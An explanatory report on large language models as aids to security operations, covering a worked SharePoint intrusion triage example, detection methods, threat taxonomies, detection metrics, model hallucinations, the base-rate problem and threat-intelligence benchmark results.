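# Large language models as reasoning engines for security analysis: threat knowledge and reliability

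## How security teams detect attacks and where language models come in

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on a huge body of text to predict the next piece of text. Its developers then tune it to follow instructions. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on LLMs. Since about 2023, researchers and security teams have been trying LLMs on defensive tasks such as identifying the technique behind an attack, reading logs and network traffic, and deciding whether an alert needs investigation. Their training text includes many manuals, vulnerability notices and incident reports from the public web, which is useful preparation for these tasks but doesn't establish that the models are reliable enough to do them.

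A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that monitors an organisation's systems and investigates alerts. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (Habibzadeh, Fevzi and Ebrahimi Atani, 2025) divides a SOC's work into detection, analysis and response, and its staff into four tiers. Tier 1 analysts, often the most junior, review each alert first. Tier 2 investigates the alerts that Tier 1 escalates, Tier 3 handles major incidents and hunts for attackers, and Tier 4 manages the SOC.

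### One event, from sensor to decision

Suppose that at 02:14 one night in July 2025, someone sends an odd request to a company's SharePoint server. SharePoint is Microsoft's software for sharing documents, and this company runs its own copy on a server reachable from the internet. The company and the records below are invented, but the attack follows a real campaign from that summer, known as ToolShell.

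A router on the way writes a flow record, which summarises one network connection without its content:

```
start     source        destination  port  seconds  packets  bytes_in  bytes_out
02:14:07  203.0.113.57  10.0.4.12    443   1.8      25       9212      5730
```

Flow records are small, so a company can keep months of them. This one looks like any short visit to a web page.

A packet capture keeps the content as well. Web traffic normally travels in encrypted form, so the company's firewall decrypts it and hands a copy to an intrusion detection sensor, which receives this:

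```
POST /_layouts/15/ToolPane.aspx HTTP/1.1
Host: sharepoint.example.com
Content-Length: 7841
[7,841 bytes of form data]
```

The sensor compares the request with its list of rules. One rule matches any POST request (a request that sends data to the server) to that particular page from a visitor who has not logged in. The sensor raises an alert:

```
02:14:08  HIGH  "Possible SharePoint ToolPane exploit"  203.0.113.57 -> 10.0.4.12
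```

The alert lands in the SIEM (security information and event management), the system that collects an organisation's security logs and makes them searchable. A Tier 1 analyst opens it and begins alert triage: the first decision on an alert, either to dismiss it or to escalate it for further investigation. She knows that somebody tried something. She does not know whether it worked. So she searches the SIEM for everything the server did in the next few minutes, and finds three lines from its audit log, the operating system's record of what processes did:

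```
02:14:09  SP01  w3wp.exe        started process  powershell.exe -EncodedCommand [...]
02:14:12  SP01  powershell.exe  wrote file       ...\LAYOUTS\settings9.aspx
02:14:15  SP01  powershell.exe  connected to     198.51.100.23:443
```

w3wp.exe runs websites on Windows servers and has little reason to open PowerShell, a command-line tool. The new file may be a web shell, a page through which an attacker can send further commands. *Exploit Public-Facing Application* (2018), an entry that the American non-profit MITRE still updates, lists much the same chain for defenders to look for: an abnormal request, then errors or unusual paths, then a web server process that starts a shell or loads strange modules, then possibly an outbound connection.

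The analyst also looks up the outside address in the company's cyber threat intelligence (CTI), evidence-based information about attackers, their methods and their campaigns. Much of it comes as prose:

> Since early July the group has attacked internet-facing SharePoint servers, left a web shell in the layouts folder and copied the servers' cryptographic keys. Compromised servers connected to 198.51.100.23.

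She escalates. Tier 2 takes the server off the network and starts to work out what the intruder reached.

In a second case, the same request comes from 10.0.9.5, the company's own vulnerability scanner, which tests every server each week. The server refuses the request, and the audit log contains no PowerShell, new file or outgoing connection, so the analyst dismisses the alert. The two alerts differ only in the source address, and almost all the evidence that distinguishes them is in other records, which somebody has to find and read.

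That reading is expensive. Habibzadeh and colleagues put labour at 80% of SOC budgets and cite industry estimates of 1.8 to 4 million unfilled security jobs worldwide, though the wide range suggests that nobody has a good count. They also describe alert fatigue, in which analysts receive so many alarms that they struggle to tell real threats from false ones. Language models are an obvious thing to try here because they can read both prose and logs.

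### Signatures and anomalies

The rule that caught the request is a signature, a description of a known attack that software can match against traffic or files. Signatures are still widely used. Martin Roesch wrote Snort, the best-known signature engine for network traffic, in 1998, and it now runs inside Cisco's commercial firewalls (Feng and Sakurai, 2025, *Network Intrusion Detection*). Feng and Sakurai describe the method as highly accurate on known threats, with few false alarms.

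Signature-based detection has several weaknesses. A signature cannot match an attack that nobody has described yet, and attackers can encrypt or re-encode their data to hide a known pattern. Someone must write and test a new rule for each new threat, and harmless traffic that resembles an attack sets off false alarms. Comparing fast traffic with a long list of rules also takes a lot of computation. The weakness most relevant to language models is that a signature matches one isolated pattern, while an intrusion may run from reconnaissance to break-in to movement between machines, with each step looking harmless by itself.

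Anomaly detection software builds a model of normal behaviour and flags departures from it, so it can catch attacks that nobody has described before. It can also flag harmless changes, such as a new backup job. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, date the first statistical detectors to the mid-1990s and report that these often overwhelmed analysts with false alarms. Neural networks came later, and Feng and Sakurai still see significant obstacles to using them in practice after more than two decades of work. Large organisations therefore tend to combine methods, using Snort or a similar engine, Suricata, to match signatures and Zeek to record network behaviour.

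*Threat detection for SharePoint vulnerabilities*, from the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, describes a real ToolShell intrusion that shows the difficulties both methods face. Microsoft's guidance of July 19, 2025 named the file spinstall0.aspx as a sign of an attack, but these intruders never used it. They loaded their own code directly into the web server's memory, and the web server never started PowerShell, so the search that settled the invented case above would have found nothing. Network addresses were little help because the intruders worked through hijacked network devices, some of them close to the victim. Fingerprints of known malicious files were also little help because the intruders newly generated many of their 50-odd payloads. They had broken in almost two weeks before the flaw became public.

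After extracting the payloads from memory and analysing them, the investigators found unusual behaviour that they could look for. The intruders' code opened Windows file-sharing connections from within the web server process, whereas Windows normally opens them from its kernel, the core of the operating system. The Centre also used its findings to write new signatures. The one it published looks for telltale combinations of text inside a program file, with one set of strings for the oldest version of the intruders' tool and another for the latest.

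### One attack under four classifications

Defenders need shared names to discuss an attack with each other. A threat taxonomy provides these names through a shared classification of attacks, weaknesses or vulnerabilities. This report refers often to four taxonomies because most tests of what LLMs know about security take their questions and answer keys from them. Each classifies a different thing, which is easiest to see when all four describe the same attack.

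CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifies individual flaws. The CVE Program's *About CVE* describes a catalogue with one record for each publicly disclosed vulnerability, so that two people who cite the same number can be sure they mean the same bug. The SharePoint flaw, CVE-2025-53770, lets an unauthorised attacker run code on the server over a network, according to its record, the CVE Program's *Microsoft SharePoint Server Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025).

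CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) names the type of mistake behind the flaw, and thousands of CVEs can share one CWE. The mistake here is CWE-502, deserialisation of untrusted data. Programs often convert an object, such as a form or a user's settings, into a string of bytes for storage or transmission, and later rebuild it. Rebuilding can trigger code, so a program that rebuilds data from an untrusted source may run an attacker's commands. MITRE's definition covers any product that rebuilds untrusted data "without sufficiently ensuring that the resulting data will be valid".

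CVSS (Common Vulnerability Scoring System) rates severity from 0 to 10. The flaw scores 9.8, which is critical (9.0 or above). The score is calculated from eight metrics, which are abbreviated in the record (AV:N, for example, means that the attack vector is the network). An attacker can exploit this flaw over the network with little difficulty, without an account and without any action by a user. The damage stays within the component's security boundary, and the losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability are all high.

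A fixed formula then computes the score from the weight assigned to each choice. For this flaw, the three impact weights of 0.56 give 6.42 × (1 − 0.44³) ≈ 5.87, and the four exploitability weights give 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.89. The sum is 9.76, which the standard rounds up to 9.8. Anyone who reads one of the eight choices differently gets a different score, so asking a model for the score mostly tests how it reads those eight choices.

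Severity is also easy to mistake for danger. NIST's *Vulnerability Metrics*, from the American standards institute that runs the National Vulnerability Database, states that CVSS "is not a measure of risk". A vulnerability scored 9.8 on a server that nobody can reach may matter less than one scored 6 on the payroll system. Some scores reflect missing information, because NIST's practice as of 2024 was to give a 10 to any published vulnerability with no details.

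ATT&CK, which MITRE started in 2013, catalogues what attackers do. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains a tactic as the "why" of an action and a technique as the "how". Sub-techniques describe the behaviour more narrowly, and procedures are the specific ways attackers have carried it out. The request at 02:14 used the technique Exploit Public-Facing Application (T1190) for the tactic Initial Access. The audit log adds PowerShell (T1059.001) and, if the new file is what it looks like, a web shell (T1505.003). An intrusion that exploits a single flaw, with one CVE identifier, can therefore have many ATT&CK labels. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security assigned fifteen techniques and sub-techniques to its case.

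People make these assignments, sometimes differently. The Canadian analysts put CVE-2025-53770 under T1190 together with three related flaws. MITRE's *SharePoint ToolShell Exploitation (C0058)* lists only two of the related flaws under T1190, and mentions CVE-2025-53770 under a different technique that covers scanning. A researcher who built an answer key from MITRE's entry alone could mark a sensible answer wrong.

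The ATT&CK catalogue also changes. Version 20, dated October 13 in MITRE's *Updates* (2026), has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for company networks. Six months earlier, version 19 removed Defense Evasion, one of the best-known tactics, and divided its contents between Stealth and Defense Impairment, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for April. SIEM rules carry ATT&CK labels, so customers of the software company Elastic had to review their rules; Elastic's *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19* explains where to find the affected ones. An LLM whose training text predates April 2026 will have learned the old Defense Evasion tactic.

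### Counting right and wrong verdicts

Tests of detection come down to counting four kinds of outcome. Take an invented model that judges 1,000 alerts, of which 50 are real attacks:

| | Really an attack | Really benign |
|---|---|---|
| Judged an attack | 40 true positives | 60 false positives |
| Judged benign | 10 false negatives | 890 true negatives |

A "positive" is a verdict of attack, and "true" or "false" indicates whether a verdict is right. Precision is the share of attack verdicts that are right, here 40 out of 100, or 40%. Recall is the share of real attacks that the model finds, here 40 out of 50, or 80%. The F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), here 0.53. F1 is low when either precision or recall is low, so a model cannot get a good F1 just by calling everything an attack.

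The error rates are calculated from the columns of the same table. The false-negative rate, the share of real attacks that the model judges benign, is 10 out of 50, or 20%. It always equals 100% minus recall. The false-positive rate, the share of benign cases that the model judges to be attacks, is 60 out of 950, or 6.3%. Negative predictive value, the share of benign verdicts that are right, is 890 out of 900, or 98.9%.

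The same model on the same night can look good or bad depending on which of these numbers is reported. It is 93% accurate, but six in ten of its alarms are false. Its negative predictive value of 98.9% is less impressive than it sounds, because attacks are rare among these alerts. A program that called all 1,000 alerts benign would miss every attack, yet it would have a negative predictive value of 95% and an accuracy of 95%, which is higher than the model's accuracy.

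The most useful metric depends on how analysts use the model's output. If they check everything the model escalates, low precision wastes their time. If the model closes alerts that nobody reviews, each false negative is an intrusion that goes uninvestigated, so the false-negative rate matters most.

For tasks with many labels, such as naming the ATT&CK techniques in a report, the same measures apply label by label. A technique the model names wrongly is a false positive, and one it leaves out is a false negative. Researchers then either pool the counts across labels (micro-averaging) or average the labels' scores (macro-averaging). Macro-averaging gives rare techniques the same weight as common ones and often produces a lower score.

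### The model as a cognitive engine

The phrase "cognitive engine" describes a language model that interprets and judges the evidence, while sensors still collect the data and firewalls still do the blocking. In the SharePoint case, a program would send the model the alert and the matching rows from the SIEM. The model would return its interpretation and a verdict, and another program or a person would disconnect the server.

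Yang and colleagues use "cognitive" in a similar sense. They divide intrusion detection into five stages (data collection, data processing, detection, event analysis and incident response) and identify four roles for LLMs: preparing data, detecting attacks, explaining decisions and, most ambitiously, directing the other tools. In mid-2025, directing the other tools was largely a proposal. Their early example, a 2024 system called IDS-Agent, could call several detection models and look up background knowledge, but did not run the whole process through to response. An agent is a language model that chooses and runs tools, reads the results and decides what to do next, so it depends on what the tools return. If the SharePoint server had never sent its audit log to the SIEM, even the best model would have had only an alert and a flow record to reason from.

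"Interpretation and judgement" is still too broad a category for reading test results, because it covers at least four jobs. Recalling means answering from pre-training knowledge, without documents or logs, such as explaining what T1190 is. Classifying means matching a given description to a category, such as naming the technique that "the web server process started PowerShell" belongs to. Interpreting means working out from raw records what happened, such as what took place on the server between 02:14 and 02:20. Deciding means choosing whether to dismiss or escalate when the evidence is incomplete and either mistake could do harm.

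A good score on one job is weak evidence of skill at another. Many people could recite the definition of T1190 but not spot it in a log. Some jobs are also harder to grade than others. Graders can check a recall answer against a catalogue, but to grade a decision they need to know whether the alert was a real attack. In the Canadian case, analysts learned the full story only after taking apart dozens of payloads.

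### Three forms of hallucination

Unlike older detection software, LLMs also produce fluent false statements. Yang and colleagues call output a hallucination if it is inaccurate, misleading or irrelevant to the context, which covers nearly every kind of error. For security work, it is more useful to limit the term to claims that the model states as fact but that are false or unsupported by the evidence given. These hallucinations take three forms, which require different checks.

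The simplest error is an invented identifier. A model might label the SharePoint attack T1190.003, which looks like a sub-technique of T1190, but MITRE lists no sub-techniques for that technique. CVE numbers are just as easy to fake. The CVE Program's *About CVE Records* requires only a year and a sequence number of four or more digits, so almost anything in that format looks real. Analysts can quickly catch an invented number by looking it up, but they have to read the entry to catch a real number that belongs to a different flaw.

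An unsupported claim about the evidence is harder to catch. A model summarising the three lines of the audit log might add that the attacker copied passwords from the server's memory. This is plausible, because attackers often do that next, but nothing in the records given to the model shows it. The claim might still be true, but checking it means searching the log for a line that supports it, which is the work the summary was meant to save.

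The third form is a wrong inference from true evidence. Suppose that a model searches the Canadian victim's server for spinstall0.aspx, correctly reports that the file is absent, and wrongly concludes that nobody has broken in. Some researchers would call this a reasoning error and leave it out of a hallucination count, so two published hallucination rates may not measure the same thing. Catching the error takes someone who knows that an intruder can work without that file, because neither a lookup nor a line-by-line comparison with the log would reveal it.

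## Why pre-training might help detection, and where it falls short in principle

LLMs might help with detection because of what they learn in pre-training, the first and largest stage of their training, which covers trillions of words. This text includes a great deal of public writing about attacks, whereas a conventional detector has only its rules or what it learned from labelled examples.

### What the training text contains

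AI companies rarely publish their training text, but some describe it in outline. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports more than 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of text. It lists Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, along with technical documentation, source code and government material, but gives no figure for how much of the text concerns security.

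In *RedSage*, Suryanto, Naseer and colleagues (2026) ran a classifier over about 15 trillion tokens of cleaned text that Common Crawl gathered between 2013 and 2024. It flagged about 125 million documents, or 89.8 billion tokens, as likely security text. That is only 0.6% of the collection, but it would take a person about five centuries to read without a break.

The authoritative part is much smaller. *Primus* (2025), a set of security texts for training models, includes 2.4 million tokens of MITRE's ATT&CK data, roughly the length of twenty novels. But blogs, vendors' reports and government advisories often repeat MITRE's labels, so pre-training exposes a model to them in many contexts.

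Some public text ties those labels to log records. *MiST* (Ovadia, Ben Zaken and colleagues, 2026) collects sources that include Sigma rules, which describe suspicious log entries in a format that works across different SIEMs, and Atomic Red Team, a library of small tests that each reproduce one attack technique. A Sigma rule might pair "w3wp.exe started powershell.exe" with the ATT&CK label for a web shell. A model that has learned thousands of these pairings could interpret the audit log in the SharePoint case without labelled examples from that company's network.

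Still, a model can be trained on a text without gaining much usable knowledge from it. Ovadia and colleagues gave two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models extra training on material derived from public security sources. Mean accuracy on security benchmarks rose by 13.1 percentage points for the model with 8 billion parameters and by 8.6 points for the one with 32 billion. The relative gains imply that accuracy rose from about 49% to 62% for the small model and from 54% to 63% for the large one, so the small model did better after the extra training than the large one did before it. Most of these benchmarks are multiple-choice exams, so the gains are mainly evidence about knowledge and provide little evidence about detection.

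### What that knowledge could add

Pre-training might help detectors get around the shortage of good training data. Companies seldom share their traffic because it contains private data and commercial secrets, as Yang and colleagues point out, so researchers train detectors on public data sets that are often outdated. Houssel, Layeghy and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Explainable Network Intrusion Detection using Large Language Models*, add that many of these data sets are artificial. Conventional detectors score almost perfectly on them, but researchers doubt that they do as well on real networks. An LLM that learned about port scans from manuals might avoid learning the quirks of one test network. In Houssel and colleagues' test, GPT-4 and Llama 3 8B both scored close to chance on flow records, but these records contain almost no language, which limits how much pre-training can help.

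The most convincing part of the case for pre-training is that it could help connect events to a goal, which signatures cannot do. An incident report might explain that separate log lines show an intruder exploiting a server, writing a web shell to be able to return, and then contacting an outside machine for orders. Public security writing is full of such accounts, so a model trained on it could suggest the motive that links the steps and even what to look for next. Yang and colleagues give the example of linking a suspicious login, an odd download and an outgoing transfer.

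An LLM can also explain its detections in words, whereas detectors built on deep neural networks often give little more than a score. Yang and colleagues expect LLMs to describe what looked wrong and why, in detail for an analyst and more plainly for a manager.

### The Cognitive NIDS design

Yang and colleagues combine these hopes in a design that they call the Cognitive NIDS (network intrusion detection system). They contrast it with the "Intelligent NIDS", which applies machine learning to structured data such as packet headers. The cognitive version also takes in logs, emails and threat reports, and it uses LLMs in the four roles mentioned earlier, each of which needs a different mix of public and local knowledge:

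| Role | Job | What public text can supply | What has to come from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor | Cleans, labels and joins records | Log formats, protocol fields, ATT&CK labels | The company's own field names and custom logs |
| Detector | Judges whether activity is an attack | What known attacks look like | What is normal on this network |
| Explainer | Gives reasons, suggests a response, writes the report | What each technique achieves and the usual remedies | What the detector relied on, and which servers the company can afford to disconnect |
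| Controller | Chooses and runs the other tools | Tool manuals and command syntax | Which tools are available and what they have just returned |

The processor depends least on local knowledge. Yang and colleagues cite a 2023 project in which researchers used ChatGPT to label intrusion detection rules with ATT&CK techniques. Nearly all the information needed for this is public, and an engineer can check the labels before anyone relies on them. In another project, a model sorted traffic features into "very important", "kind of important" and "not very important", so that a conventional detector could ignore the last group.

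Yang and colleagues are more cautious about using a language model as the detector. They concede that a pre-trained model may know too little about network attacks for complex detection, and they cite a 2024 system that gave models sample malicious payloads and intelligence on the suspect's address. A model used to explain alerts can work alongside a conventional detector. ChatIDS, an early example from 2023, used ChatGPT to explain alerts and suggest responses.

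The controller would capture traffic through a tool such as Wireshark, look up threat intelligence, change firewall rules and isolate computers. It needs the most up-to-date information of the four, since the right next step depends on what the last tool returned. Its mistakes can also do more harm than the processor's, because a wrong command can take a working server offline, while a wrong label wastes some time.

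### Knowledge with an end date

Using a released model does not change its weights, the numbers that store what it learned. Feng and Sakurai list "continuous adaptation" first among the benefits of LLMs for intrusion detection, but a system built on an LLM adapts only if someone retrains the model or gives it new documents.

A model's knowledge cutoff is less sharp than a single date suggests. OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-6 Astra* gives the model's cutoff as April 30, 2026, but according to the training summary, OpenAI's crawler kept collecting data until about May, and some other data arrived as late as August. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) defines the "reliable knowledge cutoff" as the date through which a model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable". That date is June 2026 for Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released on September 1.

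The delay can be longer than three months. The same page compares Fable 5.1 with Claude Haiku 4.5, whose reliable knowledge ends in February 2025, five months before the SharePoint flaw became public. A SOC with thousands of alerts a day has good reason to choose Haiku, because it is the fastest of the four models compared there and costs a tenth as much as Fable.

Training data also contains little text about recent changes, because people go on writing about an event for years. A model with a cutoff of April 30, 2026 may have been trained on MITRE's announcement that month that Defense Evasion was gone, but it was also trained on years of pages that use the old name.

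The usual remedy for a training cutoff is retrieval, in which a program searches current documents and adds the relevant passages to the model's input. This works well for anything with a name or number, such as a CVE record. It can't help before somebody has written the document, and the intruders in the Canadian case broke in almost two weeks before the flaw was public. General knowledge of how intruders behave is more useful in such cases. For example, a web server that starts opening file-sharing connections by itself was already odd in 2015 and still is. The cutoff therefore limits a model's recall of names more than its knowledge of what intruders do.

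### Normal is local

In 1980 the security researcher James Anderson proposed catching impostors by looking for computer use at unusual times, or for abnormal frequency, volume or patterns of access. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) quotes this list and notes that calling something "abnormal" requires an idea of what is normal for that user.

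Public text contains very little about what normal activity looks like inside a particular firm. OpenAI's crawler is not designed to reach password-protected content, and companies guard their logs more closely than most web pages. OpenAI also trains on some private data sets and, depending on users' settings, on conversations with its products, so its training data may include a few firms' logs. Those logs would still not show what is normal at a different firm.

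If a server sends 40 gigabytes to an outside address at three in the morning, it might be theft or the nightly backup, and training a model on every published attack would not show which. The second SharePoint alert was ambiguous in the same way, because only the company's own records identified 10.0.9.5 as its vulnerability scanner.

Defenders can supply the missing context. Houssel and colleagues suggest giving the model details of the computers, operating systems, installed software and firewall rules. These details describe what is on the network but not how it behaves, so the model would also need some history, such as that a particular server usually sends 38 gigabytes to a particular address every night. An ordinary program can calculate that, but somebody then has to keep the records up to date.

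Confidentiality complicates this reply. Ovadia and colleagues note that organisations with sensitive data typically have to run models on their own machines, so it is impractical for them to use models offered only through an outside service. Such an organisation may have excellent local context but have to supply it to a smaller model with less pre-training knowledge.

### Numbers as pieces of text

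An LLM receives numbers as tokens, just as it receives words. Depending on the model, the byte count 9212 in the SharePoint flow record might be split into "921" and "2", or into four separate digits. A conventional classifier receives 9212 as a quantity and can learn that anything above some threshold is suspicious, whereas an LLM has to infer the quantity from the tokens.

This matters little for a port number, which is a name made of digits. Port 443 means encrypted web traffic, and many manuals mention it. But the same number can mean different things in different fields. When Houssel and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B about a malicious flow, it identified protocol 139 as NetBIOS, an old Windows networking system. The model had applied a real association to the wrong field, because NetBIOS uses *port* 139, while *protocol* 139 is the Host Identity Protocol.

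The obvious remedy for quantities is to let other software do the arithmetic. A database can compare a million byte counts and pass on one sentence, such as "this host sent nine times its usual volume". Feng and Sakurai suggest changing the input itself, with tokens designed for network data. Models have also become much better at arithmetic since 2024, so the objection is somewhat weaker when only a few figures are involved. Someone still has to choose which comparison to make, and the one in this example requires a stored record of the host's usual volume.

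### Explanations that may not be the reason

A model can give a convincing explanation that played no part in its verdict. If it answers "attack" first and explains afterwards, it writes the explanation to fit that answer, and it could probably have defended "benign" just as fluently. Reasoning written before the verdict is more likely to affect it, but the order alone doesn't prove that it did.

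Houssel and colleagues read Llama 3's explanations for right and wrong verdicts. For one harmless flow, the model correctly recognised an ordinary lookup of a web address, but it placed the source in China when it was in Japan, and the destination in the United States when it belonged to an Australian university. The NetBIOS mistake also came with a correct verdict. In another case, the model missed an attack and gave a plausible, mostly consistent explanation for calling the traffic harmless, citing short packets and few retransmissions. The researchers did not test whether any explanation had caused its verdict, but these cases show that the quality of an explanation is a poor guide to whether the verdict is correct.

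How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. An analyst who reads "w3wp.exe started PowerShell at 02:14:09" can check the audit log for that event. If it is there, it is evidence of an attack, regardless of how the model reached its answer. Someone deciding whether to let the model close tomorrow's alerts unsupervised also needs the explanation to reflect the model's actual reasoning, because they are relying on that reasoning to work again. They could remove the PowerShell line and ask for a new verdict. If the verdict stays the same, that line probably didn't decide it.

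Without a record of which features another detector used, an LLM's explanation of that detector's verdict is only a guess. Checking against the original records also matters because attackers write part of the model's input, which is why Feng and Sakurai advise treating network input as hostile.

### A million flows and a hundred attacks

Even a well-informed and accurate detector has an arithmetic problem, because attacks are rare. Suppose a model judges 1,000,000 flow records, of which 100 are malicious, and it detects 99% of the malicious records with a false-positive rate of 1%.

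- True alarms: 100 × 0.99 = 99
- False alarms: 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999

Of the 10,098 alarms, only 99 are real, or 0.98%. At five minutes per alarm, analysts would need about 840 hours to check them all. More generally, if *p* is the share of flows that are malicious, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-positive rate, then

share of alarms that are real = *pd* ÷ (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

This is Bayes' theorem. Because *p* is tiny, the false-positive term dominates. Raising detection from 99% to 100% would add a single true alarm and leave the share at 0.99%. Lowering the false-positive rate does far more:

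| False-positive rate | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 50% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 91% |

People commit the base-rate fallacy when they judge a test by its accuracy and forget how rare the condition is. Axelsson applied the idea to intrusion detection in 1999, starting from a medical example. If a test is 99% accurate and one person in 10,000 has the disease, a patient who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill.

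He then imagined a site with a couple of dozen users that produces 1,000,000 audit records a day. Two intrusions a day, each leaving ten records, make 20 malicious records in a million. With perfect detection and one false alarm per 100,000 records, about two-thirds of the alarms would be real. With one false alarm per 1,000 records, the share would drop to around 2%, and he expected that people would then ignore the alarms.

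In the longer 2000 version of *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson compared this requirement with published test results. A few detectors came close, but several had false-alarm rates 10 to 1,000 times too high. He acknowledged that the attack rates were his own assumptions. He also knew of no experiments on how many false alarms a security officer would tolerate, so he borrowed from studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills. Different assumptions would change the exact requirement, but any detector that judges mostly harmless events faces the same problem.

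An LLM doesn't have to be the first detector, though, and its slowness is a reason not to make it one. In 2024, Houssel and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B took 14 milliseconds per flow on one graphics card, about 7,000 times as long as a random forest, a conventional classifier. At that rate, a million flows would take almost four hours. Feng and Sakurai recommend running fast conventional detectors first, then using LLMs for the slower work of interpretation.

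This arrangement also raises the proportion of alarms that are real. In the example, a conventional detector could reduce the million flows to 10,098 alarms, of which about one in a hundred is a real attack, compared with one in ten thousand of the original flows. If an LLM then classified those alarms with the same 99% detection and 1% false positives, it would miss one more attack but pass on about 98 real attacks and 100 false alarms, so about half the remaining alarms would be real. But the calculation assumes that the two stages make independent mistakes. If harmless traffic looks like an attack in a flow record, the LLM will often misclassify it too, unless it has evidence that the first detector lacked, such as the audit log or the list of the company's own scanners.

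## Tests of threat knowledge and classification

The simplest way to test what a model knows about attacks is to ask it questions that it must answer from its pre-training knowledge alone, which *CTIConnect* (2025) calls a closed-book setting. A program then compares the last line of each reply with an answer key. *CTIBench* (Alam, Bhusal and colleagues, 2024) set five tasks of this kind for threat intelligence, and later benchmarks have reused or extended them.

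### The five CTIBench tasks

The largest task is a quiz of 2,500 multiple-choice questions, mostly about ATT&CK and CWE. GPT-4o drafted most of them from MITRE's pages and similar sources, and people then removed questions that had several right answers or could not be answered from the source. One question asks which malware "triggers on a magic packet", meaning network data with a secret pattern that activates a hidden program. The options are BUSHWALK, Ryuk, SYNful Knock and Penquin. The answer marked correct is Penquin, which all five models in the first test missed. The question is not clear-cut, because SYNful Knock, which hides in routers, also reacts to specially crafted packets.

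In root-cause mapping, the model is given the description from a CVE record and must supply the CWE number. Alam and colleagues illustrate the task with CVE-2018-15506, a flaw in the media program BubbleUPnP. The description mentions an "XML External Entity Processing (XXE) attack", and only the answer CWE-611 scores. This case is close to a lookup, since MITRE lists XXE as another name for CWE-611. But many descriptions never name the weakness, and CWE had over 900 categories in 2024.

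In the severity task, the model makes the eight CVSS choices and a program calculates a score from them. The researchers then average the distance between these scores and the official ones. *AthenaBench* (Alam, Bhusal and colleagues, 2025), a successor benchmark by much the same team, includes a flaw in the open-source program AutoGPT. An attacker can run commands by giving a code branch a malicious name and opening a pull request (a proposed change to the code). The official choices are the same as for the SharePoint flaw and give a score of 9.8. A model might reason that opening a pull request requires an account, and so choose "low" instead of "none" for the privileges required. That choice lowers one weight from 0.85 to 0.62 and the score to 8.8, an error of 1.0.

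In technique extraction, the model reads a short description of malware and lists every ATT&CK technique in it. For example, Janicab, a Mac trojan, recorded audio, took screenshots, used a scheduled job to keep running and carried a valid Apple developer signature. The answer key lists four techniques: Audio Capture (T1123), Screen Capture (T1113), Scheduled Task (T1053) and Subvert Trust Controls (T1553). Suppose a model names the first three and adds Masquerading (T1036) because the signature made the trojan look legitimate. Three of its four answers are right and it found three of the four techniques, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.75.

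The threat-actor attribution test uses 50 published reports with the group's name blanked out. Because groups have many aliases, the scoring has two levels, correct and plausible. "OilRig" counts as correct when the answer key lists CHRYSENE, because the benchmark treats the two names as aliases. "APT35" counts only as plausible for a report on MuddyWater, because they are different groups that both work from Iran.

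### First scores, from 2024

| Model | Multiple choice | CVE to CWE | CVSS, average error | Techniques, F1 | Threat actor, correct / at least plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 71% | 72% | 1.31 | 0.64 | 52% / 86% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 54% | 67% | 1.57 | 0.31 | 44% / 62% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 65% | 67% | 1.09 | 0.46 | 38% / 74% |
| Llama 3 70B | 66% | 66% | 1.83 | 0.47 | 52% / 80% |
| Llama 3 8B | 61% | 45% | 1.91 | 0.16 | 28% / 36% |

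These results are dated, but one pattern in them is still useful. Llama 3 8B scored only ten points below GPT-4 Turbo on the quiz, yet its F1 score on techniques was a quarter of GPT-4's. A small model could apparently learn much of what the catalogues contain without being able to apply it to a description.

Alam and colleagues also repeated the quiz with an instruction to reason before answering. GPT-4 Turbo gained less than one point and Llama 3 8B lost more than five. The researchers suggest that the quiz mostly tests memory, and reasoning doesn't help much with a fact the model never learned.

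When rating severity, the models usually judged the attack vector, attack complexity and need for user interaction correctly. They did worse on the privileges required, the scope and the impact on confidentiality and integrity, probably because CVE descriptions often omit these details. All five models overestimated severity more often than they underestimated it, so a team that used their scores to decide what to patch first would have treated too many vulnerabilities as urgent.

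### AthenaBench and the scores from 2026

AthenaBench draws its items from live sources. Its 2,000 root-cause items and 2,000 severity items come from vulnerabilities that the National Vulnerability Database (NVD) published between January and July 2025. For the technique items, GPT-5 rewrote MITRE's descriptions as short attack scenarios, each with one technique as its answer, so that a model could not just match MITRE's phrases. In a new task, the model must identify which of MITRE's standard mitigations would help.

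Alam and colleagues also convert the severity error into a percentage, using

accuracy = 1 − (average error ÷ 7.7)

where 7.7 is the gap between the lowest and highest scores in the data, 2.3 and 10. The result flatters every model. The AutoGPT answer that was a whole point out would get 87%, and a program that ignored the description and always answered with a score near the middle of the range could not get less than about 50%.

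In spring 2026, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues reran AthenaBench and CTIBench on ten models for *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026). The table compares their AthenaBench results for two commercial models with the 2025 results.

| AthenaBench task | GPT-4o, tested 2025 | GPT-5, tested 2025 | GPT-5.4, tested May 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6, tested May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 85% | 92% | 91% | 93% |
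| CVE to CWE | 71% | 72% | 72% | 74% |
| CVSS, converted | 85% | 85% | 86% | 89% |
| One ATT&CK technique | 52% | 76% | 66% | 79% |
| Mitigations (F1) | 20% | 33% | 41% | 60% |
| Threat actor | 35% | 39% | 30% | 42% |

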